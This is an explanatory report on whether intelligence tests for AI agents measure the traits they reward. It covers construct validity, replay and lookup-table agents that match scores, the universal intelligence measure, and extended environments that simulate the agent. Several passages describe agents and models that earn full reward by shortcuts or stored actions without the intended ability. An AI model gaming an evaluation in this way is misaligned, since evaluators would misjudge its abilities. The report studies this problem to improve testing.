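# Do intelligence tests for artificial agents measure the traits they reward?

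## What it means for a test to measure a trait

An intelligence test for an artificial agent is one or more tasks whose score researchers treat as a measure of some mental ability. The agent may be a program that plays video games or a large language model that operates a computer. The ability may be as narrow as spotting a pattern or as broad as general intelligence. Psychologists have given people such tests for more than a century. They found early on that they could observe only the score and had to infer the ability from it, and researchers who test agents now have the same problem.

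A game designed to reward pattern recognition might show a row of coloured tiles that follows a rule and give the player a point for each correct guess at the next tile. One agent compares the tiles so far, works out the rule and guesses right a hundred times. Another plays back, in order, one hundred button presses copied from an earlier winning game, whatever the screen shows. If the game runs the same way every time, both agents score 100 points, though hardly anyone would credit the second with pattern recognition.

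### Agents, environments and rewards

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019), a paper on ranking agents by intelligence, describes the model that most of the theoretical work uses, a version of one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. The environment, which is whatever the agent acts in, starts by giving the agent a numerical reward and an observation, which is some information about the state of things. The agent chooses an action, the environment returns a new reward and observation, and this repeats without end. Mathematically, the agent is a function that takes the whole history of rewards and observations and outputs an action, and the environment is a function that takes the whole list of actions so far and outputs a reward and an observation. An agent's result is the sum of its rewards.

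In a video game, the actions are button presses and the observation is the image on the screen. The reward is the change in the displayed score since the last press, so the rewards add up to the final score. The same numbers could stand for gold from a mine or good ratings on a website.

This model doesn't refer to what goes on inside the agent. Alexander writes that to earn high rewards everywhere, an agent would need to "have (or appear to have)" creativity in environments intended to reward creativity, and likewise for pattern-matching. The words "or appear to have" cover the second player of the tile game, a replay agent, which outputs a fixed list of actions and ignores everything it observes. Alexander proved that for any agent in any environment without randomness, some replay agent earns the same total reward, so the tile game is not a badly designed exception.

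### Traits that nobody can observe

Psychologists' term for this problem, construct validity, dates from the 1950s. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety or creativity, that psychologists postulate in people and assume test performance reflects. This report calls such an attribute a trait. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the trait that the testers say it measures.

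What a test measures matters when somebody interprets the score as a measure of a trait. An employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks need not care what it measures, so long as high scorers turn out to be good workers. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means no linear relation.) That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. The claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs further support, because the test might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too.

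The researcher looks for results that would differ depending on whether the test measures anxiety or ambition. The test also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, .55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shock, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which is evidence against the ambition reading. The anxiety reading is better supported because it fits a network of expected relations, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, and the ambition reading does not.

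Sometimes the web yields rough numbers. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a supposed creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent (.40 squared) of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, then creativity accounts for at least 36 per cent (.60 squared) and at most 84 per cent of the variation. The lower bound is tentative, because the test may overlap with the part of the laboratory problem that has nothing to do with creativity.

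### Validity as a causal claim

Half a century later, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued in *The Concept of Validity* that this approach, with its emphasis on correlations, had overlooked a simpler criterion. In their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores.

The tile game shows how this differs from a correlational standard. Suppose a hundred agents of different sizes all play from stored lists, and larger agents hold longer lists and score more points. Suppose larger agents also happen to be better at finding patterns. Scores will then correlate with pattern recognition, perhaps very strongly, even though no agent uses it in this game.

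A mimic's score fails the causal condition for the same reason. If an engineer adds a rule-finding module to the replay agent but the list still determines which buttons it presses, the score stays at 100. If the engineer deletes the last ten entries of the list, the score drops to 90. The list, not the trait, causes the score. In an agent that finds the rule, damage to its rule-finding lowers the score. Strictly, the condition applies to tests rather than single agents, so it seems that one game can be a valid test for agents that have never encountered it and an invalid one for a group that includes replay agents.

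The requirement that the attribute exist is also harder to meet than it looks. If "creativity" turns out to be a loose label for several unrelated abilities, no environment can be a valid test of it.

Borsboom and colleagues conclude that research on validity should study the processes through which an attribute affects the score, rather than concentrate on how the attribute relates to other attributes. The older account also allowed for studying these processes, since Cronbach and Meehl thought that watching a person work through a test was among the best informal ways to learn what drives the scores. For example, if many students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score no longer indicates weak mathematics. The two camps disagree more about what validity is than about which evidence helps. The causal account specifies what must be true for a test to be valid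 but gives no procedure for checking it, and in practice the evidence is often still a pattern of correlations.

### Three kinds of supporting evidence

Psychologists sort that evidence into a few named types, and two of the names come from *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959).

- **Convergent validity**: scores agree with other tests of the same trait. Agents that do well in the tile game also do well at continuing number series.
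- **Discriminant validity**: scores agree less with tests of different traits. Tile-game scores track number-series scores more closely than they track reaction speed.
- **Criterion validity**: scores predict performance that matters outside the test. Agents that do well in the tile game go on to find more faults in factory sensor data.

Campbell and Fiske insisted that a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of other traits. Testers tend to check only that a test agrees with other measures of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts had correlations of .23 to .31 with one another, but .29 to .48 with parts of a separate test of mental alertness. The data therefore gave no reason to think that the social intelligence test measured a distinct ability.

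Convergent evidence, or agreement among tests meant to measure the same trait, is weak when an agent can mimic that trait. An agent with stored answers to five pattern tests will do well on all five, and the results will agree because the answers were stored.

These ideas have reached AI research unevenly. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, applies all three to AI agents and takes performance in real deployment as the criterion. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that few people outside the field care how a system does on a given mathematics benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule). They care whether it can do mathematics, because that decides whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced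 language-model benchmarks. They found that 53.4 per cent presented evidence of construct validity, which in some cases was no more than a suggestion that the design captured what users want. For many benchmarks, then, the inference from score to trait rests on how the tasks look. Most of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, and only 16.0 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

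A tester can easily mistake reliability for validity. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. If the replay agent plays the tile game a thousand times, it scores 100 every time. Its score is perfectly reliable but gives no evidence that the agent recognizes patterns. Caban finds the same problem where several judges score an AI agent's dealings with simulated customers. If the simulation misrepresents real customers, the judges may agree completely and still be wrong.

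### Performance, competence and shortcuts

Cognitive scientists make a closely related distinction between performance and competence, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. The usual definition of competence mentions inner knowledge, which invites the objection that it can apply only to people. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) avoid mentioning knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without competence, while a student who knows the material but panics performs badly despite being competent.

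The machine counterpart to cheating is a shortcut, a way to earn the reward without using the intended trait. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that learned to identify malignant skin cancers in photographs partly by the presence of a ruler, which photographs of harmless growths were less likely to contain. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports a subtler case, in which language models were given puzzles made of coloured grids, with each colour represented by an arbitrary code number. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to return the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed to collect the numbers that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. That rule fits every demonstration and produces the right answer, but it can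 fail if the colours are renumbered.

A method can be unfamiliar without being a shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this with addition. A system that relies on a giant table of memorised sums is not competent at addition, because it cannot answer a sum outside the table. A system that has learned a general procedure is competent, even if no human adds that way. On this view, competence depends on how far the method generalises to new cases. Beger and colleagues apply a different standard because they want to measure humanlike abstraction, though they state that they do not regard the unintended rules as incorrect. A tester therefore cannot tell whether a given rule is a shortcut without first deciding which trait the test claims to measure.

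Like the panicking student, a language model can fail a test of an ability it has. One way to find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar is to show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which is the better sentence. Another is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two strings. The second method often gives better results, as Millière and Rathkopf report from work by Hu and Frank, because the first also requires the model to make explicit judgements about sentences, which is a separate skill from tracking grammar. Limits on computation can also hide an ability. A model that fails when it must answer at once may succeed when it can write out intermediate steps.

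A test can therefore overstate or understate a trait, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a single pass or failure does not settle whether a system has a capacity. In one study, Beger and colleagues found that accuracy overstated the models' grasp of the intended ideas when the puzzles were presented as text, and understated it when the same puzzles were presented as images.

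### What different kinds of evidence can decide

Some of the questions these distinctions raise are matters of principle. Theorems can settle whether total reward could ever separate agents that have a trait from agents that lack it, and whether it helps to let the environment simulate the agent and reward it for what it would do in other situations. It takes philosophical argument to decide whether having a trait differs from behaving, in every possible circumstance, as if one had it.

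The rest is empirical, and most of it concerns Borsboom's causal condition. If a simple program that lacks the trait passes a test, a high score is not sufficient evidence of the trait. Changing an agent's environment after training can reveal which features its success depended on. Giving machines creativity tests designed for people provides evidence about whether a score has the same causes in both. Researchers can also directly examine how an agent reached a correct answer. Scores from games without instructions can help separate a model's contribution from that of the software around it. Statistics across many benchmarks address the other condition, whether there is a single trait to measure, and supply the convergent and discriminant evidence that one test cannot provide alone.

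## Formal results on what total reward can show about an agent

The replay agent earns full marks in the tile game because the game runs the same way every time. An obvious remedy is to test agents in many environments. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) defined an agent's intelligence by its rewards in every environment that a computer could run. They condensed informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turned that phrase into a formula.

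### A score summed over all environments

The universal intelligence measure gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have these meanings:

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, which here gives a probability for each possible action instead of picking a single one. Nothing else about the agent enters the formula.
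- μ is an environment, which likewise gives a probability for each possible observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards are never negative and never add up to more than 1. The cap keeps every total finite.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ, averaged over whatever chance is involved.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some fixed universal computer (one that can run any program), which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
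- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth.

Some environments must have more weight than others, because there are infinitely many and equal weights would not give a finite sum. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments so that agents gain, on average, from using Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests for people implicitly do the same. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the series for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Testers mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. The weights therefore build one kind of pattern recognition into the measure.

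Legg and Hutter argue that the measure puts simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores low, because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue fails almost everywhere else. A basic learner that records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation scores higher than both, and it improves further if it also remembers earlier steps or looks further ahead. AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its history, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and none can calculate Υ, because no program can compute K in general.

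The definition has lasted. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts definitions of this kind among the closest to a consensus. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, describe machine intelligence as a continuum with "Universal AI" as its endpoint.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated the score by generating random programs in a tiny programming language, using each as an environment and averaging an agent's rewards. They did not need to calculate weights, because each extra bit halves a program's chance of being generated. In trials of 100,000 steps, six agents ranked in the order the researchers expected, from a random agent, which scored zero, to an approximation of AIXI. This is some evidence that the measure behaves sensibly for ordinary learning programs.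 None of the six was a mimic, so the experiment could not show how the measure treats one.

### What an environment is intended to reward

The formula has no term for creativity or any other trait. Alexander connects total reward to such traits by arguing that an agent that does well across many environments intended to reward them must have them or appear to have them. Total reward over many environments is therefore connected to intelligence, or to something that functions the same way.

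Alexander explains in a footnote that he writes "intended" because assuming that an environment can succeed in rewarding creativity would beg the question. Suppose a designer builds a game in which players must invent new tools, and announces that it rewards creativity. If only creative play earns points, then a high score proves creativity, but only because we assumed it at the start. The designer's intention cannot settle whether the game succeeds, because that depends on every agent that might ever play it, including agents the designer never thought of. In psychological testing, this kind of success is called construct validity, and a description of the game cannot establish it.

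One of Legg and Hutter's own examples shows that an agent can earn full reward without using the ability an environment is meant to test. The environment has two actions, up and down, and gives a reward at each step where the agent's action differs from its previous one. They use it to show the value of memory, reasoning that an agent must relate its current action to its last, which their basic learner cannot do. Yet an agent that alternates up and down from a fixed list earns every available reward without consulting its last action or anything else that has happened.

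### A replay agent for every deterministic environment

Alexander's Lemma 2 generalises this example. Given any deterministic agent A and any deterministic environment e, Alexander constructs a replay agent B that earns the same total reward as A in e.

1. Let A play in e, and write down its actions in order: a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. Neither the agent nor the environment involves chance, so the list comes out the same every time.
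2. Define B as the agent that outputs a₁ on its first turn, a₂ on its second turn and so on, whatever it receives.
3. The environment gives its opening reward and observation before anyone has acted, so A and B start with the same ones. Both then take the action a₁.
4. Suppose that A and B have taken the same first n actions. The environment's response is a function of the list of actions so far, so both agents receive the same reward and observation. A's next action is aₙ₊₁, because that is how the list was made, and B's next action is aₙ₊₁ by definition. They have now taken the same first n + 1 actions.
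5. Applying step 4 for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on shows that the two games are identical throughout. The rewards match one by one, and so do the totals.

As Alexander points out, this means that intelligence cannot be defined as the total reward in one well-chosen deterministic environment. Every agent would then be exactly as intelligent as some agent that ignores everything. Even a deterministic game that took a century to play and required a new scientific theory at every level would have a replay agent that matched the best player.

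The lemma does not make good play easy to achieve, because someone must obtain the list before building B. This normally means running A or studying the environment closely, and it may take a great deal of creativity. But B needs none of that creativity during the test.

The proof assumes that nothing happens by chance and, in step 4, that the environment responds only to actions the agent has actually taken. The second assumption fails in extended environments, which can simulate the agent and reward it for what it would do elsewhere. The lemma also provides a separate replay agent for each environment, rather than one that does well in all of them, so testing agents in a variety of environments helps.

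### Sixteen patterns

As an example, one environment picks one of the 16 four-bit patterns at random, such as 0110, and repeats it for 12 steps. At each step, the agent guesses the next bit. The environment then shows the bit and gives a reward of 1 if the guess was right. Each pattern alone defines a deterministic environment, so the lemma applies to it, but the agent does not know in advance which pattern it faces.

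A pattern learner guesses 0 for the first four steps, then repeats the bit from four steps earlier. On average, it gets two of the first four guesses right, and it gets all of the remaining eight right, so its expected total is 2 + 8 = 10.

A replay agent has one list of 12 guesses. At every step, half of the 16 patterns have a 0 and half have a 1, so each guess is right with probability one half. The expected total is therefore 6 for any list.

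A table agent looks up its guess in a stored list of histories. To match the learner, it needs an entry for each history that can arise. There is one possible history before the first guess, two before the second, four before the third, and eight before the fourth. Each of the remaining eight guesses has 16 possible histories, one for each pattern. The table therefore has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + (8 × 16) = 143 entries. If each entry holds the guess the learner would make, the table agent makes the same guesses as the learner on every pattern, so its expected total is also 10.

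With 20-bit patterns and 60 steps, the table needs about 43 million entries (2²⁰ − 1 for the first 20 guesses and 40 × 2²⁰ for the rest). The learner's program stays almost the same, except that it looks back 20 steps instead of four.

| Agent | Expected total, 4-bit patterns, 12 steps | Expected total, 20-bit patterns, 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern learner | 10 | 50 |
| Replay agent | 6 | 30 |
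| Table agent | 10 (143 entries) | 50 (about 43 million entries) |

Varying the pattern therefore lets a tester distinguish the learner from the replay agent, provided that the tester looks at enough games. The learner scores a perfect 12 only when the pattern is 0000, and a replay agent whose list repeats 0110 does so only when the pattern is 0110. Each of these patterns comes up one time in 16, so a perfect score in one game is no evidence about which of the two agents produced it. After ten games with freshly drawn patterns, the learner's average will be above 9 about 999 times in 1,000, and the replay agent's will be below 9 about as often.

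Making the environment more varied only increases the storage a table agent needs. Forty-three million one-bit entries fit into about five megabytes, less than many photographs. With 40-bit patterns and 120 steps, the table grows to about 89 trillion entries, or 11 terabytes. The number of entries roughly doubles with each extra bit of pattern, so a tester can always make a complete table impractical, though this may take considerably more variety than it first seems.

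The variety also has to be hidden from the agent. Suppose the environment labelled each game at the start with the number of its pattern. An agent could then store 16 lists of 12 correct guesses, 192 entries in all, and score 12 every time, beating the learner. A fixed set of published tasks has much the same weakness. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces Legg and Hutter's infinite sum with a finite set of tasks, each with a weight and a performance between 0 and 1, and many benchmarks have roughly this form. If the tasks are deterministic and the opening observation identifies each one, an agent needs only one stored list per task, so the table grows in proportion to the number of tasks instead of exponentially. Legg and Hutter saw a related danger in their own measure. If a tester ran through environments from the shortest program to the longest without resetting the agent between them,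 the agent could cheat by learning the order.

### Agents that compute the same function

The table agent and the pattern learner take the same action after every history that can arise in the game. If two agents take the same action after every possible history in every environment, they are the same function π. V(π, μ) is then the same for both in each environment, because it depends only on the agent's actions and the environment. Adding the totals, averaging them, taking the worst one or weighting them therefore gives both agents the same score, so no reward total can distinguish them, however many environments it covers.

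The universal measure does little to rule out finite lookup tables, even though a table that covered every history in every environment would be infinite. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less and all scores lie between 0 and 1. They prove that for any agent, a table of its actions over the first k steps, followed by some arbitrary action forever, comes arbitrarily close to the agent's score if k is large enough, because rewards after step k count for too little to matter. This holds even for AIXI, which no computer can run. A finite table of AIXI's first moves would be an ordinary program, although nobody has a way to fill it in.

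The tables are enormous. If each reward counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, the first 90 steps account for just over 99 per cent of the possible total. Even if the environment has only two possible responses at each step, a table for those steps needs 2⁹⁰ − 1 entries, or about 10²⁷. The theorem establishes what is possible in principle, but the size of the table is the main reason for doubting that a real agent with a high score across many unpredictable environments earned it by look-up alone.

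Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. Asked about such a machine, Legg and Hutter answer that they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, so long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Similarly, they say creativity matters to the extent that it measurably affects performance. This is consistent as a definition of useful machinery, since an agent with a very high Υ is by definition capable almost everywhere. It is a weaker defense of any actual test, because a real test samples a limited number of environments, and a table that covers the sample may be useless outside it.

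Legg and Hutter make a similar point about randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should define the concept as strongly as possible and accept that their tests will fall short of that definition.

One response is to score something in addition to reward. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) consider it a major limitation that two agents that behave identically get the same score even if one needs infinitely more computation. They propose giving each agent a fixed amount of time. They advise against weighting an agent's reward by the resources it uses, because a "hyperactive" agent could then do well by acting randomly very fast. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* goes further and treats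 intelligence as a property of an algorithm and its hardware together.

Such measures can separate two agents that compute the same function, but only by the time or memory they use, which is not the trait either. A limit on time may even favour the table agent, because looking up an entry can be quicker than working out a rule. A limit on memory is more useful, since it forces the agent to store something smaller than the full table. Legg and Hutter report that Dowe wanted to strengthen Turing's conversation test in this way, by requiring a machine to have a compressed representation of its subject. This might work in the pattern game, because every entry in the 143-entry table from the fifth guess onwards depends only on the bit shown four steps earlier, so compressing the table far enough produces the learner's rule. But the tester then has to know how the agent stores its information,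 which can't be read from a list of rewards.

### Letting environments vote

Alexander objects that Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the reference machine and is biased towards simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those with 100 bits or fewer determine almost all of an agent's score. An environment intended to reward a trait such as creativity probably takes a long program to describe, in which case an agent could fail it entirely with hardly any effect on its score.

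His alternative compares two agents at a time and treats the environments as voters. Each environment in an infinite list votes for whichever agent earned more reward in it, or for a tie. A lead of 10,000 counts no more than a lead of 0.00001. A rule must then decide which sets of voters are large or important enough to win. If there were finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem would apply. Under that theorem, any rule that respects unanimous preferences and ranks two options only by how voters rank those two makes one voter a dictator. The dictator here would be a single environment, and Lemma 2 has already shown that no single deterministic environment is an adequate measure.

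With infinitely many voters, a free ultrafilter avoids this problem. A free ultrafilter is a collection of winning blocs in which exactly one of any bloc and its complement wins, the overlap of two winning blocs also wins, and no single voter wins alone. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and that nobody can exhibit one, so Alexander's comparison can be used to prove theorems but cannot be carried out on real agents.

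Even with more computing power, the results from any finite number of tests would have no influence on the voting method's verdict, because a finite set of environments is never a winning bloc in a free ultrafilter. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, a relatively small number of simple environments determine nearly all of the result. Neither method can distinguish an agent from a mimic that computes the same function, because the two tie in every environment.

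### The choice of reference machine

Alexander also objects that K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the machine that runs the program. A game about lists has a short description in a programming language built around lists and a longer one in other languages. For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. Leike and Hutter point out that when the task is only to predict a sequence, switching changes the number of errors by at most a constant.

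Agents that act have no such protection. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward for ever, or to "hell", with no reward for ever. They choose the weights so that this environment has 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Every agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001. The agent's behaviour in all other computable environments accounts for the remaining 0.1 per cent.

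Leike and Hutter use related constructions to prove that, for any agent a computer can run, some choice of universal machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their example is an agent that does nothing, but a replay agent that presses the same button forever would serve equally well. On some other machines, AIXI scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

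How much this matters in practice depends on whether such machines are unnatural, as Leike and Hutter call their own. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Legg and Veness found much the same results when they varied details of their machine, such as the number of symbols it used, although all the variants were based on one programming language. There is still no principled way to say which machines are natural. One suggestion is to admit only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, this just moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

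Alexander and Hutter (2021) propose a partial restriction in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*. They allow negative rewards and require the machine to be symmetric, so that each environment has the same complexity as its mirror image, in which every reward has the opposite sign. An agent that ignores rewards behaves identically in both, so its gains in one cancel its losses in the other, and its universal intelligence is exactly zero. This applies to every replay agent, however good its list is for a particular game.

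Unfortunately, the pattern learner from the game with 16 patterns also scores zero. It watches the bits but ignores its rewards, and the game that rewards correct guesses has an equally weighted counterpart that punishes them. To score above zero, it would have to notice the punishments and start guessing wrong on purpose. The symmetric measure excludes replay agents by requiring an agent to learn from reward, which is a different ability from recognising patterns.

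Alexander and Hutter also suggest that dependence on the machine could be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. A tester interested in chess could choose a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs. Similarly, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) suggests that a tester interested in general knowledge could measure the complexity of each environment relative to a body of text such as Wikipedia. A tester could likewise choose a machine that gives most of the weight to environments intended to reward creativity. The score would then depend mainly on those environments, and the tester would still have to show that they do reward creativity.

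## Environments that simulate the agent in order to reward self-reflection

The proof that every deterministic environment has a matching replay agent assumes that the environment responds only to actions the agent has actually taken. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that assumption to build a test for a single trait, self-reflection. The test is for reinforcement learning agents, which are AI programs that learn from rewards. The paper calls such an agent self-reflective if it takes its own hypothetical behaviour into account when it acts, as well as its rewards and observations.

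### Reacting to what an agent would do

An ordinary obstacle course might raise spikes when a player steps on a button. Alexander and colleagues imagine a course with no button, where spikes appear if the player would have stepped on one had it been there. They call this an extended environment. It is a function μ(π, x₁y₁…xₙyₙ) of both the agent π and the history so far, where each x is a reward with an observation and each y is an action. Before it gives its next reward, it can run a copy of the agent on any history and respond to what the copy does. The real agent has no memory of these runs, so rewinding an ordinary game and sending the agent down a second path would not have the same effect.

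In software, the environment makes fresh copies of the agent and trains them on whatever history it needs. This works only if identically trained copies act identically. Otherwise, a copy's action would not show what the agent would have done.

A single extended environment can detect every replay agent. Suppose that, before the first turn, the environment runs the agent once on a red screen and once on a green one. It awards 1 point if the two actions differ, and no points after that. Every replay agent scores 0 because its first action is the same whatever it sees. The environment does not detect table agents, since a table with a different action for each colour scores 1.

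To turn this into a measure, Alexander and colleagues reuse the formula for universal intelligence:

Υ_ext(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum now covers all computable extended environments whose total reward always lies between −1 and 1. The other symbols keep their earlier meanings.

The paper argues by analogy that Υ_ext measures self-reflection. If a game's rules depend on the contents of a box, and players may look inside without penalty, those who look have an advantage. In an extended environment the rules depend on the player, so an agent that examines itself should have a similar advantage, while the rewards would often seem random to other agents. The argument is informal, and the paper does not prove that a high score requires self-reflection.

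Copies of the agent can also stand in for other players. An ordinary environment with a built-in sophisticated opponent needs a long program, so it gets hardly any weight in a measure that favours simple environments. The program can be short if the environment uses the agent itself as the opponent. Alexander applies this idea to tests of social intelligence in *Extended subdomains*.

### Two agents that always act alike and score differently

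A history is impossible for an agent if it contains an action that the agent would not have taken at that point. Alexander and colleagues call two agents traditionally equivalent if they act alike after every history that is possible for them. Such agents get identical results in every ordinary environment, so they have the same universal intelligence. Alexander and colleagues prove in Proposition 6 that the agents' results can still differ in an extended environment.

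The proof uses two buttons, a and b, and one short history h. In h, the agent sees a blank screen with no reward, presses b, and sees the blank screen again with no reward.

- The constant agent presses a after every history.
- The exception agent presses b after h and presses a after every other history.

Both agents press a on their first turn, so neither can reach h, and their play looks identical. The environment first runs a copy of the agent on h. It gives 1 point if the copy presses a, and no points after that. The constant agent scores 1, while the exception agent scores 0 because its copy does not press a on h.

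The second half of the proposition is that Υ_ext itself can differ between such agents. Alexander and colleagues prove this by choosing a reference machine on which this one environment has almost all the weight.

So extended environments respond to facts about an agent that no ordinary environment can detect. But the proposition gives no reason to call those facts self-reflection. Neither agent considers its own behaviour, and each could be written in a line or two of code. An equally simple environment that rewarded b instead of a would reverse their scores.

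### The Tempting Button

In the paper's best example, the Tempting Button, a button appears at random on a quarter of turns. When it appears, the agent gets +1 for pushing it and −1 for doing anything else. When there is no button, the reward doesn't depend on the agent's action. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent on the same history, with a button added to the latest screen. The agent gets −1 if the copy pushes the button and +1 if it doesn't.

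An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5 per turn, while one that never pushes averages 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 = +0.5. Pushing is the better action every time a button appears, but an agent that never pushes does better overall.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps, with five random seeds each. Q-learning keeps a table of the estimated value of each action after each observation, and DQN replaces the table with a neural network. A2C and PPO adjust the probabilities of actions more directly. An agent that pushes a fraction p of all buttons, real and simulated, has an average score of 0.5 − p, so each score gives a rate of pushing.

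| Algorithm | Average reward per turn | Implied share of buttons pushed |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | 99.8% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

An agent that decided by coin toss whether to push each button would average 0 and beat all four algorithms. Their low scores are good evidence that they don't account for how their own dispositions affect their rewards. A high score would be much weaker evidence that an algorithm does account for this, because a program that never pushes anything gets the best result.

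### Why ordinary learners keep pushing

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that explains the behaviour of Q-learning and DQN. They study environments in which rewards depend on both the agent's action and its policy, meaning its probability of taking each action in each situation. Driverless cars face something similar, since other drivers may cut in front of them more often if they know that type of car never takes risks. Alexander and colleagues note that these Newcomblike environments are a special case of their own. In this special case, which includes the Tempting Button, the imagined history differs from the real one only in its latest observation.

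The theorem concerns value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner's estimates become accurate and it settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that each action it takes is the best one available, given that the agent has that policy. In the Tempting Button, pushing a button earns two points more than not pushing it under every policy, so a value-based learner cannot settle on leaving buttons alone. The theorem does not cover A2C or PPO.

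The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a player takes either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box. Otherwise the closed box is empty. Bell and colleagues set the prizes at 10 for the closed box and 5 for the open one. They suppose that the predictor knows the agent's policy but not what it will do on a given turn, so if the agent takes one box with probability p, the closed box is full with probability p. The expected reward is 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always takes one box. But whatever p is, taking both boxes adds 5, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both, which earns 5 instead of 10.

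In an early draft of their paper, from October 2021, Alexander and colleagues tried standard learning algorithms on a repeated Newcomb's problem and got the opposite result: the algorithms quickly learned to take one box. This was probably because the predictor was an identically trained copy that predicted the action itself, not just its probability. Taking one box therefore always paid $1 million and taking both always paid $1,000, which an agent can learn by trial and error. Bell and colleagues remark that when the predictor predicts the action directly, the problem reduces to an ordinary one. An agent can therefore do perfectly without self-reflection in an environment that simulates it, provided that the simulated situation is the same as the real one.

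A different design can succeed even on the harder kind of problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that considers a set of hypotheses and maximises its expected reward under the worst of them. The agent finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. However, its designers give it a model of the type of environment it is in, so its success is not evidence that it discovered for itself that its policy affected its rewards.

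### An agent that freezes in impossible histories

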